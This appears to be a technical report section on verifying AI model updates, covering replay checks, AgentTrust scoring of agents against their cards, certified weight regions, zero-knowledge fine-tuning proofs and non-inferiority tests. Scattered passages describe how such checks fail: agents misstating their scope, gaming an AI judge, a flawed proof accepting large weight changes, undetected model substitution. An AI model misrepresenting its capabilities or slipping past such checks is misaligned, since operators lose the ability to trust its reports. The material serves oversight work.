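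The derivation is correct, but the result holds only at a stated confidence level, so a larger difference is still possible. It also assumes that the checks resemble real requests, that the vendor cannot recognise them, and that the model stays the same afterwards. A 3% difference can still matter, since an assistant that handles 2,000 invoices a month could give a different answer on up to 60 of them. A replacement model that misbehaves only on one supplier's invoices, which make up 0.1% of the total, has a 90% chance of passing all 100 checks.

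Replay also assumes that an honest model gives nearly the same answer twice. One study compared nine models from seven providers on six types of task, running each prompt ten times at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's choice of words least random. It scored each pair of answers by the number of character positions at which they match, divided by the length of the longer answer.

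| Model | Average match with its own earlier answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.8% |
| Grok 4 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.9% |

Answers from different models matched by 11.4% on average, slightly less than even Kimi K2.5's answers matched one another. The reported design would take 9,000 calls (100 prompts, nine models and ten runs), but the stated total is 5,400, and the difference is unexplained. The models are also old by late 2026, but the three that reasoned before answering (Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5) were all in the lower half, which is a bad sign for replaying newer reasoning models.

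Some of the low scores are due to the measure itself. An extra word at the start of one answer shifts every later character, so two nearly identical answers can score close to zero. But two e-mail drafts that differ only in the account number would score almost 100%.

The bound is hard to use with models this variable because it assumes that every check passes. A match of 14.6% was the threshold that best separated same-model from different-model pairs, and the pass rate there was 57 percentage points higher for same-model pairs. If about 2% of different-model pairs pass, as reported, only about 59% of same-model pairs do. An honest service with that pass rate would have a 0.5% chance of passing even ten checks in a row.

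An operator can allow some failures, but this weakens the bound. Two failures in 100 checks raise it from 3% to about 6%. A better approach would be to measure the declared model's failure rate first, then test whether the running service fails more often. This is much easier with a highly repeatable model such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the invoice assistant, the operator could compare only the extracted total and due date. This comparison would ignore harmless differences in wording and detect the changes that matter to the clerks. But it would be a weaker test of which model is running, because any competent model should extract the same total. In the nine-model comparison, answers from the same model matched 12.2 times as well as answers from different models on mathematics, but only 2.6 times as well on JSON, a structured data format.

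Replay is also limited when several agents work in sequence. Suppose one agent reads an invoice, another approves it and a third schedules the payment. If nobody can replay the first agent's work, a perfect replay of the other two shows only that they handled its output correctly. The operator needs another check on that output, such as a clerk comparing the total with the scanned invoice.

### Testing behaviour against the card

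Replay compares a system with an earlier version or a declared model, so it cannot detect a card that was wrong from the start. AgentTrust, an open-source tool from Red Hat, compares the agent's behaviour with the card itself. It generates requests within the declared skills, requests clearly outside them, and requests just outside them that use similar vocabulary. A language model then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance.

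If the operator has access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called. This can expose an agent that calls a tool its card does not cover and then replies "I can only help with weather-related queries", which would get a high score if only the text were checked.

| What the records show | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No violation | The text score stands |
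| A declared tool used for a request outside the card's scope | The score falls by half |
| An answer from the model's memory where a tool call was expected | The score for that answer becomes zero |
| A tool that matches no declared skill | The agent's entire score becomes zero |

AgentTrust uses the calls an agent makes on requests within its declared skills to work out which tools to expect. A language model then checks whether each of those tools fits a skill on the card. For example, a tester could ask the invoice assistant to change a supplier's bank details. If the card lists only "looks up suppliers" and the assistant calls the record-editing tool, its score should fall to zero.

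The testing tool can find an undeclared capability only if some request leads the agent to use it. An assistant that has the editing tool but declines every test request would look compliant, though a manifest hash would reveal the new tool immediately. The hash would not reveal that the assistant uses permitted tools to answer questions far outside its card. Operators should use both checks if they can.

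The zero-score rule also makes results depend on the number of tests. An agent that uses an undeclared tool on 1% of test requests has a 10% chance of getting a zero after ten requests and a 63% chance after 100. Each score should therefore include the number of requests tested. If 100 randomly chosen requests produce no violation, the violation rate on such requests is at most about 3% with 95% confidence, the same bound as in the replay checks.

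Red Hat acknowledges that the judge may share the agent's weaknesses and that an agent could learn to write answers that the judge rates highly. AgentTrust tests only single exchanges, and its expectations become unreliable for agents with dozens of tools because the test requests may never trigger some legitimate tools. It also finds violations only after they happen, so the runtime still has to block forbidden actions.

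## Proving that changed weights keep an ability

A replay check can show that a vendor has changed the invoice assistant's model, but not whether the new weights extract totals as well as the old ones did. Someone who holds the weights can try to prove that the ability remains, because a neural network is a fixed calculation whose outputs can be bounded mathematically. One approach compares the old and new networks after an update. Another finds a set of weight values that all keep the ability, then restricts every later update to that set. An operator who rents a model over the internet can use neither approach and has to rely on statistical tests that don't require access to the weights.

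### Bounding the difference between two networks

*Differential verification* proves that two networks give nearly the same output on every input in a chosen region. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, developed it for networks of simple neurons that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If *f* is the old network, *f*′ the new one, *X* the region and ε the permitted difference, the property is:

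|*f*′(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in *X*

The two networks must have the same layers, but their weights can differ. In the experiments, the new network was a compressed copy that stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting gives a loose bound on their difference. Suppose *f*(*x*) = 2.1*x* and *f*′(*x*) = 2*x*, with *x* between −1 and 1. The outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so subtraction allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1*x*, which never exceeds 0.1. The bound is loose because the separate ranges don't account for both networks receiving the same *x*.

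ReluDiff works through both networks together, one layer at a time, and bounds the difference between each neuron and its counterpart. If the final bound is larger than the allowed difference ε, it tries sample inputs in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the input region in two and repeats the analysis on each half. It ends with a proof or a counterexample, unless it runs out of time.

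ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties across 49 networks, while the two older tools in the comparison each proved at most 413. The largest network recognises handwritten digits and has 4,096 hidden neurons. ReluDiff proved all 100 of its properties when three pixels could take any value, but only 22 of 100 when every pixel could vary by three shades of grey out of 255. *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) obtained tighter bounds, ran up to 1,000 times faster, and could handle changes of up to six shades on the same network.

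Two networks whose scores differ only slightly can still give different answers. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so if "invoice" leads "credit note" by 0.01, a tiny change in the scores can reverse the order. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that checking whether two networks always pick the same class is coNP-complete, so the check is probably slow in the worst case, and also finds that bounds on the difference between the networks' scores do not help with it.

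An alternative is to require the same class only where the old network is confident. If the old network gives its top class a probability of at least 90%, the top score leads every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If every score changes by less than 1, the lead shrinks by less than 2, so the new network must pick the same class. This makes proofs possible over much larger regions, but it leaves out inputs where the old network's top probability was below 90%. For the invoice assistant, those probably include the bad scans that worry the clerks most.

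Checking for agreement with the old network can also reject an update that improves a declared ability, because an update that corrects the old network's mistakes has to differ from it wherever it was wrong. And each update needs a new proof.

### A region in which every version passes

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, avoid both problems by setting a requirement on accuracy and proving it for many possible networks at once. Let θ be the current weights, and let φ(θ, *x*, *y*) be 0 if the network with weights θ gives the right answer *y* to the input *x*, and 1 if it does not. A *locally invariant domain*, their term for a certified region, is a connected set *T* of weight values that contains θ and satisfies:

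E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in *T*

Here E is the average over all cases the task could present, and δ is the highest acceptable error rate. The set containing only θ satisfies the definition if the current network is good enough, but that set permits no updates, so the aim is to find a large *T*.

In practice *T* is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. If training pushes a weight past either limit, the software sets it back to that limit, a step called projection. The projected weights lie in *T*, so the updated network meets the requirement whatever data or training method produced the update, even if someone poisoned the data.

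The weights therefore stay in the box *T* after every update, and because the box is fixed, small losses cannot add up from one update to the next. To protect several tasks, the developer computes a box for each and projects the weights onto the overlap, which can shrink but not grow as tasks are added.

### Interval bounds on a network of two neurons

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use *interval bound propagation* to prove that every network in a box gives the right answer to a case. This method replaces each weight with its range and carries the ranges through the calculation.

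Suppose a tiny network decides whether a number on a page is the invoice total. It has two inputs, one hidden neuron *h* and one output neuron *y*:

*h* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)

*y* = *vh* + *b*

The network answers "total" if *y* is positive. Let the trained weights be *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = −1, *v* = 1 and *b* = −1. For a case with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5, where the right answer is "total", the network computes *h* = 1.5 and *y* = 0.5. Now suppose each of the four weights can change by up to 0.1.

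| Quantity | Trained value | Lowest value in the box | Highest value in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 1.5 | 1.9 − 0.55 = 1.35 | 2.1 − 0.45 = 1.65 |
| *vh* | 1.5 | 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.215 | 1.1 × 1.65 = 1.815 |
| *y* | 0.5 | 1.215 − 1.1 = 0.115 | 1.815 − 0.9 = 0.915 |

The lowest possible *y* is above zero, so every network in the box gets this case right. If each weight could move by 0.2, the lowest *y* would be 0.8 × 1.2 − 1.2 = −0.24, and the proof would fail. The proof works as long as no weight can move by more than about 0.13.

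Interval propagation never misses a wrong answer, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose *h* lies between 1.35 and 1.65 and feeds two scores with fixed weights, *A* = *h* and *B* = 0.9*h*. *A* is always higher because *h* is positive. But the method bounds each score separately, even though both depend on the same *h*. The highest *B*, 0.9 × 1.65 = 1.485, exceeds the lowest *A*, 1.35, so the method cannot rule out that *B* is higher.

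These errors grow as a network gets deeper or wider. A small change in an early layer widens the ranges in every later layer, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep network to end up almost frozen.

The software bounds the error rate on a test set by counting the cases where it cannot rule out a wrong answer. If there are 50 such cases out of 1,000, the bound is 5%. One pass takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

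### Making the box larger

The limits of the box, written α, are numbers that an optimiser can adjust. It tries to make the box as large as possible while keeping the computed error bound at or below δ. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine the two aims in one function:

*L*(α, λ) = |*T*(α)| + λ(δ − average of φ_IBP)

|*T*(α)| is the size of the box, φ_IBP is the interval bound on the error for one case, and λ is a penalty that is never negative. The optimiser alternates between changing α to raise *L* and changing λ to lower it. When the error bound is above δ, the penalty grows until the box shrinks. When the bound is below δ, the penalty falls and the box can expand.

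Both signs in the paper's update formulas are reversed, so a program that followed them as printed would shrink the box. This is probably a misprint, since the box grows in the reported runs. The guarantee does not depend on these formulas, because a separate calculation checks the finished box.

That final check uses true accuracy. The optimiser instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, because accuracy jumps whenever an answer flips and gives the optimiser no slope to follow.

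A smaller box turned out to be more useful than the largest one. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early. The optimiser seems to have enlarged the box by freeing weights that hardly affect the output, while allowing almost no change in the weights that the next task needed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes as the box grows and pick one later, such as the one closest to the weights that training proposes.

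### The sampling margin

The definition of *T* refers to the average over all possible cases, but a developer has only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality covers the gap. For *N* independent cases with scores between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the sample average by more than the following margin with a probability of at most β:

√(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the computed bound must therefore be about 6.1% or lower, so the software must clear at least 939 of the 1,000 cases. With only 100 cases, the margin is 12.2 percentage points, so even clearing every case would not certify an error rate of at most 10%.

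The paper applies the inequality to one updated network, but the guarantee must cover every network in the box at once. Applying the inequality to the interval bound instead would repair the argument. Once the box is fixed, the software either clears a case for the whole box or does not, so the share of uncleared cases is an ordinary average. In the long run, no network in the box can have an error rate higher than that share.

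Since each case is either cleared or not, an exact binomial calculation also works and is less strict, allowing about 84 uncleared cases instead of 61. The difference is larger for the invoice assistant, whose declared success rate is 97%. Even if every case were cleared, Hoeffding's inequality would require at least 1,665 cases, while the exact calculation would require 99.

The cases behind the certificate must be separate from those used to choose the box. The optimiser expands the box until the cases it is given are about to break the limit, so the box fits those cases better than it fits new ones. For example, a box chosen with a single invoice could be enormous and still pass on that invoice, though most of the networks in it might fail on the next invoice.

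Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues specify that the evaluation cases should be held out during training, but their printed algorithm passes the first task's training data to the routine that computes the box. If the experiments followed it without a further held-out check, their certificates apply only to the training cases. A developer should keep three separate sets of cases for training, choosing the box and certifying it. A developer who also compares the certificates of ten saved boxes and picks the best has to widen the margin from 3.9 to 5.1 points to cover all ten.

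### What the experiments certified

The experiments differ greatly in how much of the network could change.

| Experiment | Protected task | Weights that later updates could change |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, learned two at a time | The earlier pairs of digits | All weights of a small network with two convolutional layers |
| Small photographs, learned two classes at a time | The earlier pairs of classes | Only the classifier on top of ResNet18, an image network |
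| Hate speech | Comments from the Jigsaw dataset | One linear layer |
| Sentiment in several languages | English reviews | One linear layer |

On the digits, the method did about as well as standard ways of preventing forgetting. Of those, only an older interval method gives a guarantee, and its boxes were prone to collapsing. In the harder versions of the test, where the network isn't told which pair of digits it is looking at, average accuracy still fell as the number of tasks grew.

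A follow-up on two of the digit tasks shows how much the guarantee can limit learning of a new task. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the second task was only 20%. When the developer had a sample of the second task and froze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least to it, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such a sample, the best result from freezing weights was 39%. Standard deviations were around 20 points, but a certified region is still much more useful to a developer who knows roughly what the next update is for.

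On the photographs, accuracy was again competitive. When the network only had to separate animals from other things, the guaranteed minimum was lower than the accuracy that methods without guarantees reached in practice. Worst-case bounds are often low because they also cover updates that nobody would make.

The two text experiments used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a large model produces to represent a text. For hate speech, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took embeddings from five models, including ones from OpenAI and Alibaba, and trained a linear layer to classify the Jigsaw comments. They certified a box for that layer and then updated the layer on each of five other datasets. Updates within the box sometimes did slightly worse on the new data than training without one, but the certificates often guaranteed a substantial share of the original accuracy. For sentiment, they trained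 a classifier on English reviews and then on other languages, with results close to those of a standard method. The paper plots the certified values for all four experiments but does not list them.

Both text experiments average accuracy over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The sampling margin then has to be calculated for each class. If 100 of 1,000 test comments are hateful, the margin for hateful comments is at least 12 points.

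Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present the text results as the first evidence that such guarantees can work in real language-model systems. But the large models never changed, and a single linear layer is the easiest case because its inputs are fixed and each class has its own weights, which makes the interval bound on each case exact. For the invoice company, the method might protect a small classifier that sorts scans into invoices and credit notes. The certificate would no longer hold if the vendor changed the model that produces the embeddings, even with every classifier weight still inside its box.

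### Keeping an agent's actions safe

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same kind of box for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agents move around small grids. For each position, the developer lists the moves that could lead straight into danger, such as a hole in the ice. The network gives each move a probability, and the agent takes the most probable one. For any weights in the box, this move must be safe in every position where some move is unsafe.

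The optimiser needs a smooth condition that guarantees the most probable move is safe. Suppose a position has *m* safe moves and their combined probability is above *m*/(*m* + 1). Then at least one safe move has a probability above 1/(*m* + 1), while the unsafe moves together have less than 1/(*m* + 1), so the most probable move is safe. With two safe moves, for example, a combined probability above two thirds is enough.

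The theorem follows from four assumptions: the grid has a finite number of positions, each position has at least one safe move, the original agent already meets the condition, and the agent always takes its most probable move. The last assumption is essential because an agent that picked moves at random according to their probabilities could still take an unsafe one. No sampling margin is needed because the developer lists every dangerous position.

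Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one map, retrained them on a second, and tested them on the first again. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid bad ones. The baseline, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to important weights but still allows them. The table gives averages over ten runs. "Safe choices" is the share of dangerous positions in which the agent's top move was safe.

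| Agent | Frozen Lake: safe choices | Frozen Lake: reward | Poisoned Apple: safe choices | Poisoned Apple: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.96 |
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 0.00 | 93% | 0.91 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 0.30 | 93% | 1.02 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.91 |

SafeAdapt kept every choice safe and matched ordinary retraining on the second map in both games. But in Poisoned Apple, its reward on the first map fell by more than half, just as it did with ordinary retraining. The proof covers only the forbidden moves, so an agent that never collected an apple could also satisfy it.

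### Proving only the form of an update

A customer who cannot see the weights cannot check that a vendor kept them inside a box. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) addresses a related problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The publisher of the base model and the company that fine-tunes it each publish a commitment, a short code that ties them to particular weights but keeps those weights secret. The fine-tuner then proves that the difference between the two sets of weights has a declared form.

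One form of weight change is sparse, meaning that at most a stated number of weights changed. Another is low-rank, which fits low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A change of rank 8 is a sum of eight pieces, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. The protocol turns the claimed pieces and the actual change into polynomials and compares them at a random point. If a change claimed to have rank 8 actually has rank 16, the polynomials differ, and for matrices up to 4,096 by 4,096 the chance that they match at the random point is below 2⁻²⁴³.

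The low-rank argument is correct, but the test is exact. If the fine-tuner adds a rank-8 change to weights stored in 16 bits, rounding alters many entries slightly, so the stored difference will almost always have a rank above 8. An honest fine-tuner would then fail the test unless the committed weights had enough precision.

**An error in the norm proof.** The third form limits the overall size of the change to a declared value *B*. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The protocol adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this *m* times, and accepts if every total is below a threshold. For 40 totals and a failure probability of 0.5%, the stated formula gives a threshold of about 4.4*B*. According to the theorem, an accepted change is then no larger than about 1.35*B*, except with that probability.

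The theorem is false. Its proof needs to show that small totals are unlikely when the change is large, but it uses the formula from a lemma that shows only that large totals are unlikely when the change is small. If a fine-tuner changes a single weight by 4.4*B* and leaves the rest alone, every total is either 4.4*B* or −4.4*B*. Both are just within the threshold, so the protocol always accepts this change, even though it is more than three times as large as the theorem allows.

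The reported result does not fit the stated threshold either. Shang and colleagues report that the protocol rejected 498 of 500 changes of size 1.5*B* that were spread evenly over the weights. For such changes, each total should approximately follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5*B*, so at least one of 40 totals would pass the 4.4*B* threshold only about 13% of the time. A better test would limit the average of the squared totals, because the expected value of that average equals the squared size of the change.

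Shang and colleagues tried all three proofs on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with rank-8 LoRA. They used the rank proof for 48 attention matrices, the norm proof for 24 other matrices and the sparsity proof for the token embedding. The combined proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the full list of changes. Creating it took 6.2 minutes, and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so the proof size and times would be different in a secure version. The error in the norm proof affects the 24 matrices that relied on it. Their declared limit was 3.0, but a change of 13.2 to one weight would have passed.

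Proving that a weight change has a certain form, such as sparsity, reveals little about what the model can do. For example, a proof that GPT-6 Astra's tiny edit to the Qwen model was sparse would have been correct, but it would not have indicated the large gain in the model's mathematics score. Shang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend testing behaviour as well.

In principle, a vendor could combine the two kinds of proof by proving in zero knowledge that its new weights lie inside a certified region. Customers would then know that the protected ability remains without seeing the weights. The vendor would need to prove a separate range for each weight. A single limit on the size of the change would work poorly, because it could be no larger than the narrowest range in the box, and the boxes in these experiments allow some weights almost no change.

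### The distance to large language models

The digit network with 4,096 hidden neurons has about four million weights, roughly a thirtieth as many as GPT-2, a 2019 model, and current leading models are far larger than GPT-2. In the certified-region experiments, only the small digit network could change in every layer.

Language models pose other obstacles besides their size. Their attention layers multiply computed values by each other, so uncertainty in one range widens another. Interval propagation as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe it also assumes that each neuron's output never falls when its input rises, but some functions common in language models dip slightly before rising. They suggest that this assumption can be relaxed, and argue that the method can in principle handle models of any size. But they have not shown a box for a whole language model that leaves enough room for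 change to be useful.

Generated text adds another difficulty because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. For a short answer such as an invoice total, if the model always picks its most probable token, the proof only has to show that each token of the correct answer remains the top choice when the earlier tokens are also correct. Extracting a total then becomes a short series of classification problems, though the bounds would still have to stay tight enough through every layer of the model for each one.

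A certificate also holds only if everything except the weights stays the same. If the operator rewrites the standing prompt or changes how the software scans a page, the network receives inputs that the earlier calculation didn't cover.

Certifying a region of weights can prove that a model keeps its ability on a named task, but not that it gains no new ones. The region is meant to leave room for learning, and in the experiments, a new ability learned inside it counts as a success. Even if the vendor could certify the invoice assistant's extraction of totals, fine-tuning on old e-mails could keep the weights inside the region, preserve the certified accuracy and still teach the assistant how the company words a payment approval.

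## Statistical tests across a series of updates

An operator without access to the weights can still run the old and new versions on the same invoices and compare the results. The usual method is a *non-inferiority test*, which comes from drug trials. It tests whether a new version is worse than a comparator by no more than a stated margin.

The test assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the version passes only if the results make that assumption implausible. Suppose the margin is two points and the operator runs both versions of the invoice assistant on 2,000 invoices. There are 40 invoices that only the old version gets right and 32 that only the new version gets right, so the new version scores 0.4 points lower. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference is above −1.1 points with 95% confidence, so the new version passes. With 50 invoices and the same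 rates, that lower limit would be about −4.8 points, and the version would fail. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case. If the operator treated that as a pass, a worse version would be more likely to pass when tested on fewer invoices.

A version that is really one point worse still has about a three in four chance of passing the test with 2,000 invoices. If it then becomes the comparator, the next version can lose another point in the same way.

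### Bio-creep

Drug researchers call this effect bio-creep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the control for the next generation of trials. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, margins typically aim to preserve at least half of the older drug's effect. If three new drugs in a row each kept exactly half of the previous drug's effect, the third would have an eighth of the original effect.

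In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in software that updates under a plan agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration. They simulated a classifier and measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). To pass a comparison, a new version had to be better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. The table gives average sensitivity over 50 runs. The first two results are for the last approved version, and the third is an average over the whole run.

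| Policy | Comparison for a new version | Slow decline | Rise, then swings | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None; no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | None; every update accepted | Uninformative | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Reset | Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | First version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Bad approval count | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
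| Bad approval ratio | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the slow decline, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, even though each update looked like a reasonable trade by itself. Under the Reset policy, about nine such updates passed and sensitivity fell by seven points.

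Comparing only with the first version failed in a different way: it protected the original level of performance but none of the later gains. In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. The Baseline policy kept approving the declines because even the weaker versions compared well with the first one.

Feng and colleagues' remedy is to compare each candidate with every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. Each comparison can then use the full error level, because a bad candidate is approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail. A separate budget limits errors across candidates. The count policy allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds, and a test's share of the budget becomes available again once the test leaves the window. Under the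 ratio policy, proven improvements also add to the budget.

The remedy slows good updates, as the last column shows. It also gives no useful guarantee over an unlimited period, because the budget would run down and never recover. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic policy.

A changing population is harder to handle. In one simulation, the ranking of the versions kept changing, and the count policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same.

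In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) found similar losses in systems that use a language model to rewrite their own prompts. They also studied a rule that keeps every task category within a tolerance η of its starting score. They proved that if no estimated score is off by more than *q*, no category ever falls more than η + 2*q* below its true starting level, however many updates the rule accepts. The error counts twice because both the starting score and the current score are estimates. If the rule uses each category's highest score so far instead of its starting score, the same bound applies relative to the category's best level, so the rule also protects gains.

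In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, edited the prompt for six categories of task, such as multiplication and simple geometry. In 13 of 30 runs without a check on each category, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting score at some stage. In one run, the average score rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. None of these losses remained in the final prompt, so an operator who tested only the last version would have missed them.

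No category fell that far in 30 runs with a check against the starting or best scores. None did in 15 runs with a check against the latest version either, but those runs accepted only about four edits each, too few for small losses to add up. In longer simulations where improving one category often harmed another, 20% to 58% of runs lost a category with the latest-version check, compared with under 1% with the other two.

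### Evidence-Governed Evolution

The adoption rule that Lonkar proposes compares protected capabilities with a fixed reference version. It is part of a longer procedure called Evidence-Governed Evolution:

1. The developer freezes the candidate, so nobody can change it during the test.
2. The tester draws fresh cases that nobody used to build or tune it, and runs it and its comparator on each one.
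3. The tester computes a lower bound on the difference in each score and applies the adoption rule to these bounds, not to the measured averages.
4. The candidate first handles a small share of the work (a "canary" release), and the operator restores the old version if it does badly.

The cases have to be fresh because an update can fit reused cases too closely. In another experiment by Hamm and Zhang, a rule that reused ten cases per category overstated the gain by 6.8 points when the editing model could see those cases, and by 4.6 points when it could not. With 40 cases per category, the error was about one point.

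**The error budget.** If an operator tests 20 bad candidates at an error level of 5% each, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Lonkar instead sets a total error probability α for the whole series. With *R* tests per candidate, each test of candidate number *j* gets the following error level for sampling, and the same again for errors by the evaluator:

3α / (π²*j*²*R*)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so each of the two parts adds up to α/2 and the total is α, even if the series of updates never ends. With α at 5% and three tests per candidate, the first candidate gets about 0.5% for each part of each test, and the hundredth gets about 0.00005%. Rejected candidates are counted too, so a developer cannot restart the count after a failure.

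If a language model marks the assistant's answers, it may prefer the new version's layout and give that version credit for wrong totals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that scores used to accept updates can rise while correctness on an outside measure falls. To correct for this, the tester in Lonkar's procedure scores a second fresh sample twice, once with the everyday evaluator and once with a trusted method, such as a clerk following written rules.

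Let *d* be the average difference between the versions on *n* cases according to the everyday evaluator. Let *w* be the average amount by which the evaluator favours the new version on the *m* cases in the second sample. With error levels *e* and *c* for the two samples, the lower bound on the true difference is:

*L* = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*) − *w* − √(8 ln(1/*c*)/*m*)

The two square roots allow for sampling error. The second is larger for the same sample size because the evaluator's error can range from −2 to 2, while a score difference ranges only from −1 to 1. The proof correctly shows that if every sample is fresh and independent, all the bounds in the series hold at once with probability at least 1 − α.

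The correction is wasteful, though, because the tester already has trusted scores for both versions on the second sample and could test those directly. The first sample would then be unnecessary, and for the same sample size and error level, the sampling margin would be half the second square root. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, where the true difference is ten points above the threshold, the full correction takes 84,564 cases per test, including 67,651 that need trusted scores. The direct test would take about 4,230. A bound that accounts for how rarely the evaluator and the trusted procedure disagree could make the correction worthwhile.

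Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation that used random numbers and no real agent. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten candidates, and each candidate had an even chance of being 25 points better or 10 points worse than the version in use. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 25 points, a rule without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns, while the corrected rule accepted none in any campaign. The other three campaigns may have had no harmful candidates to accept, since about three in 3,000 would have none by chance.

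With 5,000 cases in each sample, the corrected rule accepted between 53% and 76% of the good candidates, depending on the evaluator's bias. Under the stated design, the chance of acceptance should be almost the same at every bias, so these figures may contain an error. With 20,000 cases in each sample, the rule accepted all the good candidates. In another test, the evaluator's bias was 25 points on the test cases but five points on the cases used to measure it, and the rule accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign. A clerk who checks only clean scans could cause the same failure if the evaluator is more lenient on bad scans.

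### Replacing the reference

Vendors retire old models, so a reference version must eventually be replaced. Lonkar therefore requires a "bridge test", in which the new reference must not be worse than the previous one by more than a tolerance ρ. Bridge tests use fresh cases and part of the same error budget.

Let *Q* be the true score on one ability, *A*₀ the original reference, and *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ its three replacements. The current version *A* has passed a test against *A*₃ with tolerance ε. Its difference from the original is the sum of four smaller differences:

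*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*₀) = [*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*₃)] + [*Q*(*A*₃) − *Q*(*A*₂)] + [*Q*(*A*₂) − *Q*(*A*₁)] + [*Q*(*A*₁) − *Q*(*A*₀)]

If all the confidence bounds hold, the first bracket is at least −ε and each of the others is at least minus the tolerance of its bridge test. For *K* replacements, this gives:

*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₁ + … + ρ*ₖ*)

If ε is two points and each bridge tolerance is one point, the invoice assistant can lose at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 points after three replacements. An extraction score of 97% therefore can't fall below 92%, regardless of the number of ordinary updates between replacements.

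An operator who wants a permanent limit on total loss can halve the tolerance at each replacement. Tolerances of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on never add up to more than two points, which limits the total loss to four points. But with a Hoeffding bound, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of cases needed. While the original version still runs, comparing each new version directly with it is better, because the tolerances then don't accumulate.

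The sum is valid only if every bridge test uses the same scoring and the same kind of cases. If suppliers change their invoice layouts between two replacements, *A*₁ may be one point worse than *A*₀ on the old layouts and five points worse on the new ones. The first bridge test, which used the old layouts, would have measured only the one-point drop.

### The number of cases

Setting the evaluator aside, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling margin of √(2 ln(1/*a*)/*n*) for paired differences between −1 and 1, where *a* is the error level. To bring it down to 0.02 at an error level of 0.001, the operator needs:

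*n* = 2 ln(1,000) / 0.02² ≈ 34,500 cases

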